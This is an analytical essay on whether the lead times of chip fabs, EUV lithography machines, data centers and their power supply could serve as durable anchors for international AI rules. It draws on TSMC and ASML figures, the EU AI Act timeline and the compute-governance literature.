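# Construction lead times of chip fabs, data centers and power supply as anchors for AI rules

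## The argument for tying AI rules to slow construction

The lead time of a chip factory (fab), a data center or a power plant is the time from the decision to build it until it works at its intended capacity. Lead times matter to AI governance because AI companies replace their models within months, while governments need years to agree on a rule. A rule that describes today's models may therefore fit no model on the market by the time it applies. The physical equipment behind AI changes more slowly, so a treaty could instead refer to fabs, the machines inside them, large data centers or their electricity supply. A physical object or quantity that lawmakers write into a rule because it changes slowly is called an anchor. It is not obvious that any of these would make a good anchor.

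### From chip design to power supply

An AI chip starts as a design. Nvidia, a Californian company, had over 90 percent of the market for data center graphics processors, which run most AI, according to figures from 2021 to 2023 collected in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Google, Amazon and Huawei also design AI chips. Nvidia has no fab, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others.

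For the most advanced chips, that foundry is nearly always TSMC, of Taiwan. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for process generations of 10 nanometers and below, and Samsung had the rest. (The nanometer figure is a generation label and no longer matches the size of anything on the chip.) A leading-edge fab makes chips with the most advanced process then in volume production. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on those chips, using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only ASML, of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines.

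A processor die on its own would sit idle much of the time because it lacked data. Manufacturers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, right beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Joining processor and memory this closely in one package is called advanced packaging. TSMC also leads in this field, with a method it sells as CoWoS.

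The packaged chips then go into servers and the servers into data centers, where fast networking links the chips into a cluster that can work on one job. A few cloud companies, above all Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own much of this capacity and rent it out. AI developers also commission data centers for their own use. OpenAI plans nearly seven gigawatts of capacity through its Stargate project, at a projected cost of more than $500 billion over four years, according to Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank.

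Electricity is the least concentrated link. Utilities, grid operators and permitting authorities decide when a site gets a grid connection, and they differ from region to region. Rostoum writes that connection queues in the United States are years long.

A step in this chain is a chokepoint if so few firms or states control it that a government can enforce a rule there. The bottleneck is the input whose scarcity currently limits how much AI computing anyone can add. EUV lithography is a chokepoint even in years when the industry isn't short of ASML's machines, while electricity can be the bottleneck without ever being a chokepoint.

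### Training computation, computing capacity and power draw

Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Sastry and colleagues put it at about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Computing capacity is the number of operations hardware can perform per second (FLOP/s), whether or not anyone is using it to train a model. Analysts usually give the size of a cluster of mixed chips in H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Power draw is the electrical power a site takes from its supply, measured in watts.

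A formula connects the count with the rate:

training computation = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. If training achieves 30 percent of that, as Sastry and colleagues assume, the cluster needs about 39 days to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster a tenth the size needs a little over a year. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the networking and the cooling roughly double that, so the large cluster needs about 140 megawatts.

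These conversions are not fixed. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so a limit of 140 megawatts allows more capacity with each chip generation. A limit on capacity does not cap training computation, because a developer can train for longer. Lawmakers have already written both training computation and cluster capacity into rules, and the choice between them affects what a rule limits.

### The pacing objection

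The pacing objection is the claim that AI changes too fast for international rules to keep up. The European Union's AI Act is a natural test case, though one fairly favorable to international rules, because the EU has a parliament and a court that can bind its members, which most international bodies lack.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament and Council agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on August 1, 2024, according to the Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). Obligations for providers of general-purpose models applied a year later, and their enforcement began in August 2026. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the rules for listed high-risk uses at December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products follow in August 2028, more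 than seven years after the proposal. An amending law postponed both sets of rules to those dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that this law appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026. Most of the Act was to apply nine days later.

AI developers release new models faster than lawmakers put rules into effect. Anthropic released new versions of Claude Opus, its top model at the time, in May, August and November 2025. On November 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents as an upgrade to version 5.1. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the computation used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. At that pace, it would have grown about 400-fold in the 52 months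 between the Commission's proposal and the first obligations for general-purpose models.

The United States and China have not yet agreed on a rule for AI. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) notes that the two presidents discussed AI guardrails in the spring of 2026 and signed nothing. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither passage limits what anyone may build. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US trade representative as seeing "no specific new AI developments"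 in the meeting.

After another meeting in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work. So three rounds of talks at the highest level in a year have produced no binding text on AI.

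The European dates are good evidence that a first rule takes years, but weaker evidence about how long it takes to revise one. The AI Act has a procedure for updating its computation threshold, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the Act has no formula for doing so automatically. The objection also applies most strongly to rules that describe models. If a treaty took five years to negotiate but concerned something that hardly changed in that time, the delay would postpone the rule without making its text obsolete.

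### The reply from compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI through the computing power ("compute") it needs. Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for it. They compare the inputs to AI development (data, algorithms, skilled people and chips) and ask which of them a government could control.

Chips are detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of them in one place with a large power supply. The Iowa data center that Microsoft used for models like GPT-4 probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts, and by one estimate only around 140 data centers in the world were in that size class in 2023. Chips are also excludable, since anyone who wants to use one must own or rent it, and capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to others. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption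 algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their specifications, which nobody can do with talent. Their supply chain is also concentrated, with only one or two firms at several of its steps.

Rules for data center AI chips could also leave nearly everyone else's computing unaffected. These chips made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

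Sastry and colleagues base their case on governments' ability to find, count and withhold chips. Slowness is not among their four properties, and the closest they come to it is remarking that chip supply is hard to increase quickly because the barriers to entry are high. Their case does not show that a rule about chips will still make sense in ten years, and they are rather pessimistic that it will. They warn that thresholds and control lists can go out of date "fairly quickly", either by missing a new technology or by continuing to restrict an item that anyone can buy. They want regulators to review the details at least once a year.

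Rostoum, a later writer who favors strict American export controls on chips, presses the point harder. She argues that the controls work best as a "moving target" and that governments must update them faster than workarounds can take hold. In her view, controls from 2023 are already outdated for the hardware of 2026. She is writing about a rivalry in which one side means to stay ahead, and a treaty between equals might need less frequent updates. But both face the same problem, because any text that specifies a chip's performance refers to a product that improves every year or two.

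Ansari's qualification is about verification. He surveys twenty mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would most need, such as on-chip counters that record how much computation a chip has done, are the least developed. He cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that these counters need 18 months to four years of development and then another four years to spread widely enough. That makes five and a half to eight years, longer than the EU took from proposal to enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models. He argues that, meanwhile, the period in which a few firms dominate advanced chipmaking is ending.

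The controls themselves may hasten this. Sastry and colleagues write that restricting China's access to AI chips gives it a stronger economic incentive to build a supply chain without US involvement. They think this would be extremely hard but could, over time, result in a wholly separate chain. A US official said in mid-2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. According to Rostoum, the company was aiming to make 600,000 of its top model alone in 2026. The threefold rise is only suggestive, because it compares an adversary's estimate with Huawei's own target.

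These points narrow the idea of an anchor but don't refute it. The numbers in a hardware rule need frequent revision, but the list of places to inspect may last longer, since ASML's monopoly and the need for very large sites have both outlasted several generations of models. Whether each bottleneck will last long enough has to be judged separately.

### Four tests for an anchor

People who call a piece of hardware "slow" can mean several things by it, and the arguments for anchors tend to slide between them. Four questions separate the meanings:

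1. Build time: how long does one unit take, from the decision to build until it works at its intended capacity?
2. Growth of supply: how fast does the world's total grow?
3. Persistence: for how many years does the thing remain the bottleneck?
4. Link to capability: how closely does the quantity track what AI systems can do?

Supply can grow quickly even when build times, the figure usually quoted, are long. Suppose ten fabs make all the world's AI chips, and a new one takes three years to build. Companies started building ten more two years ago, twenty last year, and forty this year. Twenty fabs will be running next year, forty the year after, and eighty the year after that. Supply doubles every year, even though each fab takes three years to build.

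With a three-year build time, the example has seventy fabs under construction and ten in operation. In general, if supply multiplies by *g* each year and a unit takes *L* years to build, the number under construction is *g*^*L* − 1 times the number running, here 2³ − 1 = 7. A regulator who can count the sites knows how many fabs can open in the next three years, because a project started tomorrow would not finish in time. A long build time therefore gives warning of growth but does not hold it down. Only a limit on how many units companies can build at once does that, such as a shortage of lithography machines or trained crews.

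Output can also grow without new buildings. A foundry can move production lines from phone processors to AI chips. In 2022, AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end output, so foundries had plenty of capacity to move, even allowing for AI chips using far more silicon than phone chips. A better design also gets more FLOP/s out of the same wafer.

Persistence can fail even when build time and growth both look favorable. Rostoum lists fab capacity, advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory, power generation and grid connections as current constraints on AI computing, but they will not stay equally tight. If a treaty rations grid connections and memory then runs short, the ration will not restrain anyone until memory production catches up. Persistence matters less for a chokepoint, because a government can use it to track or refuse deliveries even when supply is ample.

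The link between computation and capability is the hardest to establish, because better algorithms keep lowering the computation that a given ability requires, and some abilities never required much. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, beat human experts at its task after training with fewer than 10^23 operations, around a hundredth of what GPT-4 used. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, allowed for such cases by making its reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences than for other models.

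## Building a leading-edge chip fab

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new leading-edge fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production. Other published figures range from 12 months to seven years, and most of that spread comes from differences in what people count as the start and the finish.

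### From an empty site to full output

The owner first has to find a site, and few are suitable. According to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a fab may need hundreds of acres of seismically quiet land, well away from highways and railways because vibration disturbs the equipment. The fab can use around five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes. The owner also needs permits, but the McKinsey Global Institute estimates that these add only a few months, since owners can pursue them while crews are already building.

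Builders then put up the shell, which is the building itself, and the cleanroom inside it. Semiconductor Digest reported figures for a typical large fab from Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at Exyte, a construction company that has worked on close to 300 fabs. The cleanroom covers 40,000 square meters and holds 2,000 machines ("tools"), each with about 50 connections for process materials and utilities. The fab costs more than $20 billion, of which only $4–6 billion is for the building.

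Technicians then install and connect the tools. During qualification, engineers run wafers through the line until it produces working chips consistently, and each customer must also test its own designs on it. In the last stage, the ramp, the fab processes more and more wafers while engineers raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

A fab can reach full output long after its first output. TSMC names its process generations N4, N3 and N2 (nominally 4, 3 and 2 nanometers), with A16 and A14 to follow. N2 entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. Two quarters later, it brought in 3 percent of the company's wafer revenue, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Its share reached 8 percent in the third quarter, according to the Chinese transcript of the October call in 张, *台积电法说会* ("TSMC earnings call"),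 and Wei expects annual capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027. An announcement of "volume production" therefore comes early in the ramp, and the lead time ends a year or more later.

The seven-year figure counts from the start of process development. Wei said in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build capacity for it and ramp it up. That range applies to a newcomer without a process. A company building another fab for a process it already runs can skip development, so Wei's figures of three years and seven are consistent.

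### Why published build times differ

The most quoted regional figures are Blaschitz's, which put the time from permitting and design to the start of wafer production at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. His figure for Taiwan, about 20 months, comes from one very large fab that belonged to a US-owned company he declined to name. He drew the general conclusion that building in the West takes twice as long, but one quick project is weak evidence for an average.

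VerWey found that 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took a mean of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. McKinsey also counts from the start of construction, and its figures are lower for Asia.

| Source | From | To | Taiwan | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte, in Semiconductor Digest | permitting and design | start of wafer production | about 20 months (one fab) | 34 months | 38 months |
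| VerWey, 1990–2020 | start of construction | start of production | 21 months | 23 months (with the Middle East) | 24 months (all the Americas) |
| McKinsey Global Institute | start of construction | initial production | 12–16 months | about 24 months | about 24 months |

None of the three rows measures leading-edge fabs alone. VerWey's sample includes fabs of every kind and excludes extensions of existing sites, which TSMC and Samsung often build. McKinsey's comparison assumes a 28-nanometer fab, many generations behind the leading edge. All three rows stop at the beginning of production, so Wei's one to two years of ramp must be added. An analyst at the industry association SEMI, whom LaPedus quotes in *Which Chipmakers Are Building New Fabs in '25?*, estimates that a fab can begin volume production 18 to 24 months after construction starts. That looks optimistic for a first advanced fab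 in a new country.

Size seems to matter less than location. In VerWey's data, projects for 100,000 or more wafers a month took between 655 and 731 days depending on the region, close to the overall mean. Location matters more than it used to. The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s (though the later figure is based on only 22 projects), while Taiwan's rose from 610 to 642.

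VerWey partly blames American permitting. But he counts from the start of construction, so permits that a company obtains before then cannot explain an increase of 253 days. McKinsey points to longer working hours in Asia and to Western regulation that requires more complicated designs. Blaschitz attributes the difference to practice. He said Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain, because the crews build fabs every day and don't need the extra detail.

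If he is right, American build times should fall as companies build more fabs there. Governments want them to fall too, and VerWey wrote his brief to recommend ways to speed up construction. A treaty that assumed a fixed three years for a new fab could be wrong within a decade if some signatories' industrial policies succeeded.

### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

In 2020, TSMC picked Phoenix for its first advanced American fab, with a budget of $12 billion. TSMC says the plan has since grown to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the total at 12 fabs and packaging plants. Five of the fabs have reached site preparation or a later stage.

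| Fab | Process | Construction | First tools | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | from 2021 | December 2022 | since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | from 2022 | fourth quarter of 2026 | planned for third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | from spring 2025 | planned for September 2027 | planned by end of decade |
| Fourth | not listed here | site preparation in July 2026 | – | – |
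| Fifth | no process announced | from December 4, 2026 | – | no date announced |

In December 2022, with construction of its first Arizona fab well under way, TSMC received the first tools and promised production in 2024 (TSMC, 2022). It met that date, and the fab has made N4 chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Volume production therefore began four to five years after TSMC chose the site and about two years after the first tools arrived.

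The second fab is at least half a year behind its original plan. At the same ceremony in 2022, TSMC said that it had begun building the fab and would make 3-nanometer chips there in 2026. It finished the structure in 2025, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the tools will not move in until the fourth quarter of 2026. Production should start in the third quarter of 2027. *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that Wei calls this ahead of schedule, and it is a little earlier than the date he gave in April 2026. The second fab will have taken more than four and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, while Blaschitz gives 38 months for the United States, including permitting and design.

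Some of that time may have been voluntary. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that the timing of the newest Arizona investment depended mostly on the market and customer demand. A company can leave a finished shell empty and fill it when orders pick up. Once the tools are in the second fab, TSMC expects to reach production in less than a year, half the time it took at the first. An inspector who wants to know how much new capacity could appear at short notice should therefore count finished shells. Groundbreaking comes much earlier. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) reported in May 2025 that TSMC had recently broken ground on the third fab, and the tools for it are due about 28 months later.

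The groundbreaking ceremony for the fifth fab was on December 4, 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that the company gave no production date. A reasonable guess is 2031, based on the first two fabs, or 2030 if the crews have learned as much as Wei says.

Building a fab takes less time in Taiwan. On October 15, 2026, TSMC announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, with production planned for the first half of 2028, 14 to 21 months after the announcement. The company has completed 20 fabs and packaging and testing plants in Tainan, and it has made 3-nanometer chips in volume since late 2022. It may also have begun preparing before the announcement. Still, a regulator who relied on the Arizona dates would expect this fab about three years too late.

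### More AI chips without a new fab

TSMC can also raise its output of AI chips without building anything, and in 2026 it has relied heavily on this. One way is to convert lines from an older process to a newer one, since the shell and cleanroom already exist and many of the tools can stay in use. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer tools in Tainan to make 3-nanometer chips, and it shifts work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines depending on which have spare capacity. It also plans to close two of its oldest fabs, which process 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, and use the space for leading-edge work. LaPedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen expects TSMC to convert some 28-nanometer capacity to 3 nanometers as well.

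Revenue gives a rough idea of how much this adds:

| 2026 | TSMC revenue | 2 nm | 3 nm | 5 nm | High-performance computing | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $35.9 billion | – | 25% | 36% | 61% | 26% |
| Second quarter | $40.2 billion | 3% | 30% | 33% | 66% | 22% |
| Third quarter | $46.7 billion | 8% | 33% | 28% | 68% | 21% |

(The shares for each process are of wafer revenue, the last two columns of total revenue.)

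Between the first and third quarters, 3-nanometer chips rose from 25 to 33 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, while its total revenue grew by 30 percent. If wafer revenue grew at the same rate, TSMC earned about 70 percent more from 3-nanometer wafers. None of the new 3-nanometer fabs opens before 2027, so this large increase must have come from existing sites. Converting production lines to 3-nanometer chips can't account for all of it, because TSMC was also getting more wafers out of the same equipment, and higher prices may have contributed.

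The other way is to give AI chips a larger share of the wafers. TSMC reports AI accelerators together with server processors and networking chips as "high-performance computing". Revenue in that category rose from about $21.9 billion to $31.8 billion between the same two quarters, which accounts for roughly nine tenths of the company's growth. Smartphone revenue rose only slightly, from a little over $9 billion in the first quarter to just under $10 billion in the third. TSMC seems to have given the new capacity to computing without taking much from phones, though phone makers may have received fewer wafers for the same money if prices rose.

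Reallocating existing capacity can add only a limited supply of computing chips. If computing took over all of TSMC's production, TSMC's computing revenue would rise by a little under half at current prices. There is more room to reallocate within computing, where accelerators and server processors compete for the same wafers. Wei said in July that TSMC works with its customers to balance the two. At the moment, AI agents are increasing demand for ordinary processors too, which makes it harder to shift wafers to accelerators.

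Both routes make the number of fabs a poor guide to the supply of AI chips over a year or two. They would still be available if new construction stopped.

### Rules that could apply to a fab

The lightest rule would require owners to register each leading-edge fab before they start to build it, giving its location, process, planned number of wafers a month and expected dates. Few companies would have to take part, since McKinsey counts only three that make leading-edge chips. A fab would be very difficult to hide, because it costs $20 billion and Exyte estimates that its construction takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. Much of the information is already public. For example, TSMC names its sites and gives a target date for most of them.

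The register would have to be updated when plans change. TSMC decided only this year to use its 3-nanometer process in its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which was on SEMI's list of fabs due to start construction in 2025. Converted lines are a bigger problem, because a register that covered only the most advanced process would miss a 5-nanometer line until it was converted to 3 nanometers. The register would therefore need to include every line that an owner could convert. If TD Cowen is right about TSMC's plans, that might include 28-nanometer lines, which many more companies run.

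It would also need to name the operator separately from the owner. Elon Musk plans a chip factory called Terafab, and TSMC is discussing whether it could use capacity there. According to 张's transcript, Wei left the form of cooperation open but insisted that TSMC run the plant.

Inspectors could check which tools a fab has installed and how many wafers it starts each month. They would find it harder to tell what the wafers are for, because processors and AI accelerators use the same kind of leading-edge technology, according to Wei. To find out, they would need the foundry's order books, which show what it is producing and for whom.

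To make sure that customers don't stockpile its chips, TSMC checks the progress of AI data centers, including their buildings, locations and racks. In October, Wei added that TSMC had sent its own teams to look at construction and power supply at American sites. The company does this to avoid building too many fabs, but the same information would help a regulator trace chips from wafer to data center. Customers would surely resist handing it over. Wei lists customer trust among the three foundations of the business, next to technology and manufacturing, and a foundry that reported its customers' orders to a foreign government would put that trust at risk. An international body with strict confidentiality rules might avoid this problem, though it would have to win over competing companies and competing states.

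An output cap would be the most intrusive option, and its effect would depend on what it counts. Inspectors could easily check a cap on wafers, but a foundry could still double its output of AI chips by doubling their share of production. The cap would also loosen with each new process that fits more circuitry on a wafer. TSMC says that its A14 process will fit close to 20 percent more circuitry into the same area than its N2 process, and use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. A wafer cap would also affect makers of phones and cars, which are not its target. A cap on AI chips would spare them, but it would require a legal definition of an AI chip, and such definitions quickly become outdated.

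A limit on new fabs would be easier to draft and to check, but it would be slow to curb capacity growth. TSMC has nearly 20 plants under construction, and unless the limit covered them too, they would keep adding capacity for years after it took effect.

The register looks like the most durable of these options. It would cost little, and it does not depend on how good the chips are. But it would not slow anything down, so states that want to limit AI would still need another measure.

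### How fabs do on the four tests

New fabs take long enough to build that they give useful warning of added chip capacity. Wei's figures add up to three to five years, and the Arizona fabs fit that range. The warning is shorter for a repeat fab in Taiwan and shorter still for equipping a finished shell. Converting an existing line gives no warning if no one outside the company knows about it.

Chip supply can also grow without new buildings. TSMC's budget for new plant and equipment in 2026 is $60–64 billion, against $101 billion for the previous three years together, and the company expects revenue to grow by about 44 percent this year. New buildings alone would not produce that growth. TSMC has nearly 20 plants under construction, some of them for packaging, which is no more than it has already completed in Tainan alone. If new plants were the same size as old ones and took three years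 each, they would produce growth of at most 26 percent a year. Part of the difference is that new fabs are bigger and their wafers more expensive. The rest comes from higher output at existing sites, which construction times do not limit.

Wei expected supply to stay very tight through 2027 and demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030. But he also said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, so wafers may no longer be the scarcest input for some of them. Fabs will probably remain a chokepoint for longer than the shortage lasts, because a newcomer needs five to seven years for development, construction and ramp-up, and even a rival with government support and plenty of money can't avoid that delay. TSMC, the largest foundry, plans to start volume production of A14 in 2028 and of two variants in 2029, so negotiators can already know which processes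 it intends to be running when a treaty comes into force.

The link to capability is the weakest of the four. GeekRadar reports that, according to Apple, TSMC's first Arizona fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, for products including iPhones, iPads and watches. An inspector could not distinguish that work from the production of AI accelerators by the number of wafers alone.

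## Supply of EUV lithography machines

A foundry with the land, permits and money for a leading-edge fab may still have to wait for its lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers. ASML sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year, so a shortage could slow the growth of chip supply even if fabs are built on schedule.

### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and projects a reduced image of the pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest lines it can print in one exposure have a width roughly proportional to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The previous generation of machines, which still prints most layers of even the most advanced chips, uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometers.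 The best of them, immersion DUV machines, have a film of water under the lens that raises the NA to 1.35, which gives a ratio of 143 nanometers. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometer light and has an NA of 0.33, which gives a ratio of 41 nanometers, so it can print lines about three and a half times finer.

EUV machines produce their light by hitting molten tin with lasers 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into a light-emitting plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines need a vacuum, and mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Carl Zeiss needs months to make the mirrors. Even a good one reflects only about 70 percent of the light, which leaves less than 3 percent after ten reflections. With a weak light source, exposures therefore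 take longer and the machine processes fewer wafers an hour.

The mask and the wafer each sit on a moving platform called a stage. The two stages move in step while a narrow band of light scans across the pattern, and then the wafer shifts to the next position. Each layer has to line up with the ones beneath it. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives a maximum alignment error of 1.1 nanometers for current machines.

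ASML sells two kinds of EUV machine. Standard, or low-NA, machines cost about $180 million. High-NA machines, which have a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.55, cost about $380 million and can print 8-nanometer features instead of 13-nanometer ones. ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel now uses high-NA machines for some layers of its latest PC processors. TSMC does not plan to use them for its A16 or A14 processes, so low-NA machines will probably print most AI chips until at least the end of the decade.

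### Decades of development, months of assembly

An industry consortium began developing EUV commercially in 1997. ASML joined two years later and had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV came only in 2019.

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* explains some of the delay in developing EUV machines. ASML tried liquid xenon in its light source before switching to tin droplets. It shipped demonstration machines from 2006, a full prototype in 2010 and a model for mass production in 2017. Printing wafers reliably and at scale was harder than producing some EUV light, and ASML's engineers could only learn to do it with machines running in chipmakers' fabs. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to keep the work going through more than a decade without commercial production. ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon,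 never built a profitable EUV machine.

A new competitor would have to repeat much of this and would also need suppliers. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. ASML's contracts bar its most important suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors works only with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it. In 2013, ASML bought Cymer, which makes its light sources.

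No other way of printing fine patterns is close to replacing EUV in processor fabs. Canon sells a nanoimprint machine, which presses the pattern into the coating like a stamp. A single particle under the stamp can ruin a die, and no major foundry has committed to the method for processors. Substrate, an American start-up, is working on X-ray lithography. Another, xLight, is working on a light source powered by a particle accelerator. It plans to feed this light into ASML's machines, so its success would strengthen ASML's position.

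ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July 2026 that assembling and testing an EUV machine had recently taken about 22 weeks and that the company was aiming for 15 or 16. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that customers wait more than a year between order and delivery. A low-NA machine therefore takes much less time to build than the fab around it, though a High-NA machine takes 250 engineers another six months to put together at the customer's site, according to Intel. An inspector with access to ASML's order book would have a year or more of warning before delivery, compared with about four months if they waited for assembly to begin.

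### How many machines ASML can deliver

| Year | Low-NA | High-NA | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | 2 | sold |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | sold |
| 2026 | about 65 | – | planned |
| 2027 | about 85 | – | planned |
| 2028 | about 110 | – | under study in July 2026 |

The usual totals of 44 machines for 2024 and 48 for 2025 include High-NA machines, as ASML's *Annual Report 2025* shows, but the figure of 65 for 2026 does not. Comparing 48 with 65 therefore understates the growth in low-NA sales, which is 48 percent rather than 35 percent. Futurum's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* forecasts only modestly higher High-NA revenue in 2026 than in 2025, which suggests a handful of machines on top of the 65. The last two rows apply percentages from ASML (2026), which planned 30 percent more low-NA capacity for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028.

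In July, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in a video interview (ASML, 2026) that the company had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028. By October, ASML expected its planned supply to fall short of demand in both years, and it was looking for ways to add more than 30 percent in 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that some customers had asked about placing orders for 2029 and even 2030. These inquiries may overstate future purchases, because customers who fear a shortage have reason to ask for more than they will buy.

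Production capacity limits the supply of EUV machines. Cutting the production time per machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16 would let ASML make 38 to 47 percent more machines in the same cleanroom space, which is more than it needs for the 2027 increase in output. ASML is also shortening its tests and switching cleanroom space from research to production. Its suppliers have to keep pace, and this may be hardest for Zeiss because its mirrors take so long to make.

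Newer machines also process more wafers an hour. Most of the low-NA machines that ASML sold in 2025 expose 220 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the previous model, according to the company's presentation in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. The roadmap in Tom's Hardware includes models that expose at least 260 wafers an hour in 2027–2028 and 300 in 2030–2031. If all of the roughly 110 machines for 2028 ran at 260, they would together expose three times as many wafers an hour as the machines ASML sold in 2025. The capacity ASML adds each year would then grow by 43 percent a year, compared with 36 percent for the number of machines.

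### From machines to wafers to AI chips

The number of wafers that one machine can support depends on how many EUV exposures each wafer needs:

wafers per year = wafers per hour × hours in a year × share of time in use ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

Suppose an EUV machine exposes 220 wafers an hour and runs 70 percent of the time, and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures. The machine can then support about 67,000 finished wafers a year. A wafer has room for about 60 processor dies the size of the H100's. If 40 of them work and each AI chip contains two, the machine supports about 1.3 million AI chips a year. If each wafer needs 25 exposures and the machine runs half the time, it still supports about 770,000.

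At that rate, the 65 machines planned for 2026 could print the processor dies for roughly 88 million AI chips a year. At two kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, those chips would draw about 175 gigawatts, as much as 1,250 clusters of 100,000 H100s. AI companies are buying far fewer chips than that, and most of the new machines will print other things, such as phone processors and memory. The memory maker SK Hynix alone ordered about 30 EUV machines in early 2026, for delivery over two years.

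AI companies can outbid other buyers for wafers, so a shortage of EUV machines would probably raise the price of phones long before it stopped anyone from building a data center. The Next Web's conclusion that the pace of data center construction "is ultimately gated by" ASML's deliveries is therefore too strong. For the same reason, the number of EUV machines is a weak indicator of what AI systems can do.

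The example also shows that a government that secretly obtained two or three EUV machines, and had everything else a fab requires, could print the processors for several of the largest AI clusters each year. Inspectors would therefore have to account for every EUV machine.

### The same chokepoint, with growing output

ASML has been the only seller of EUV machines since they were first used to make commercial chips, so a 2019 treaty requiring inspectors to monitor those machines would need no correction today. A 2024 treaty limiting ASML to 42 low-NA machines a year, its total for 2024, would have had little effect at first, but by 2028 the same limit would block more than 60 percent of the output that ASML is considering.

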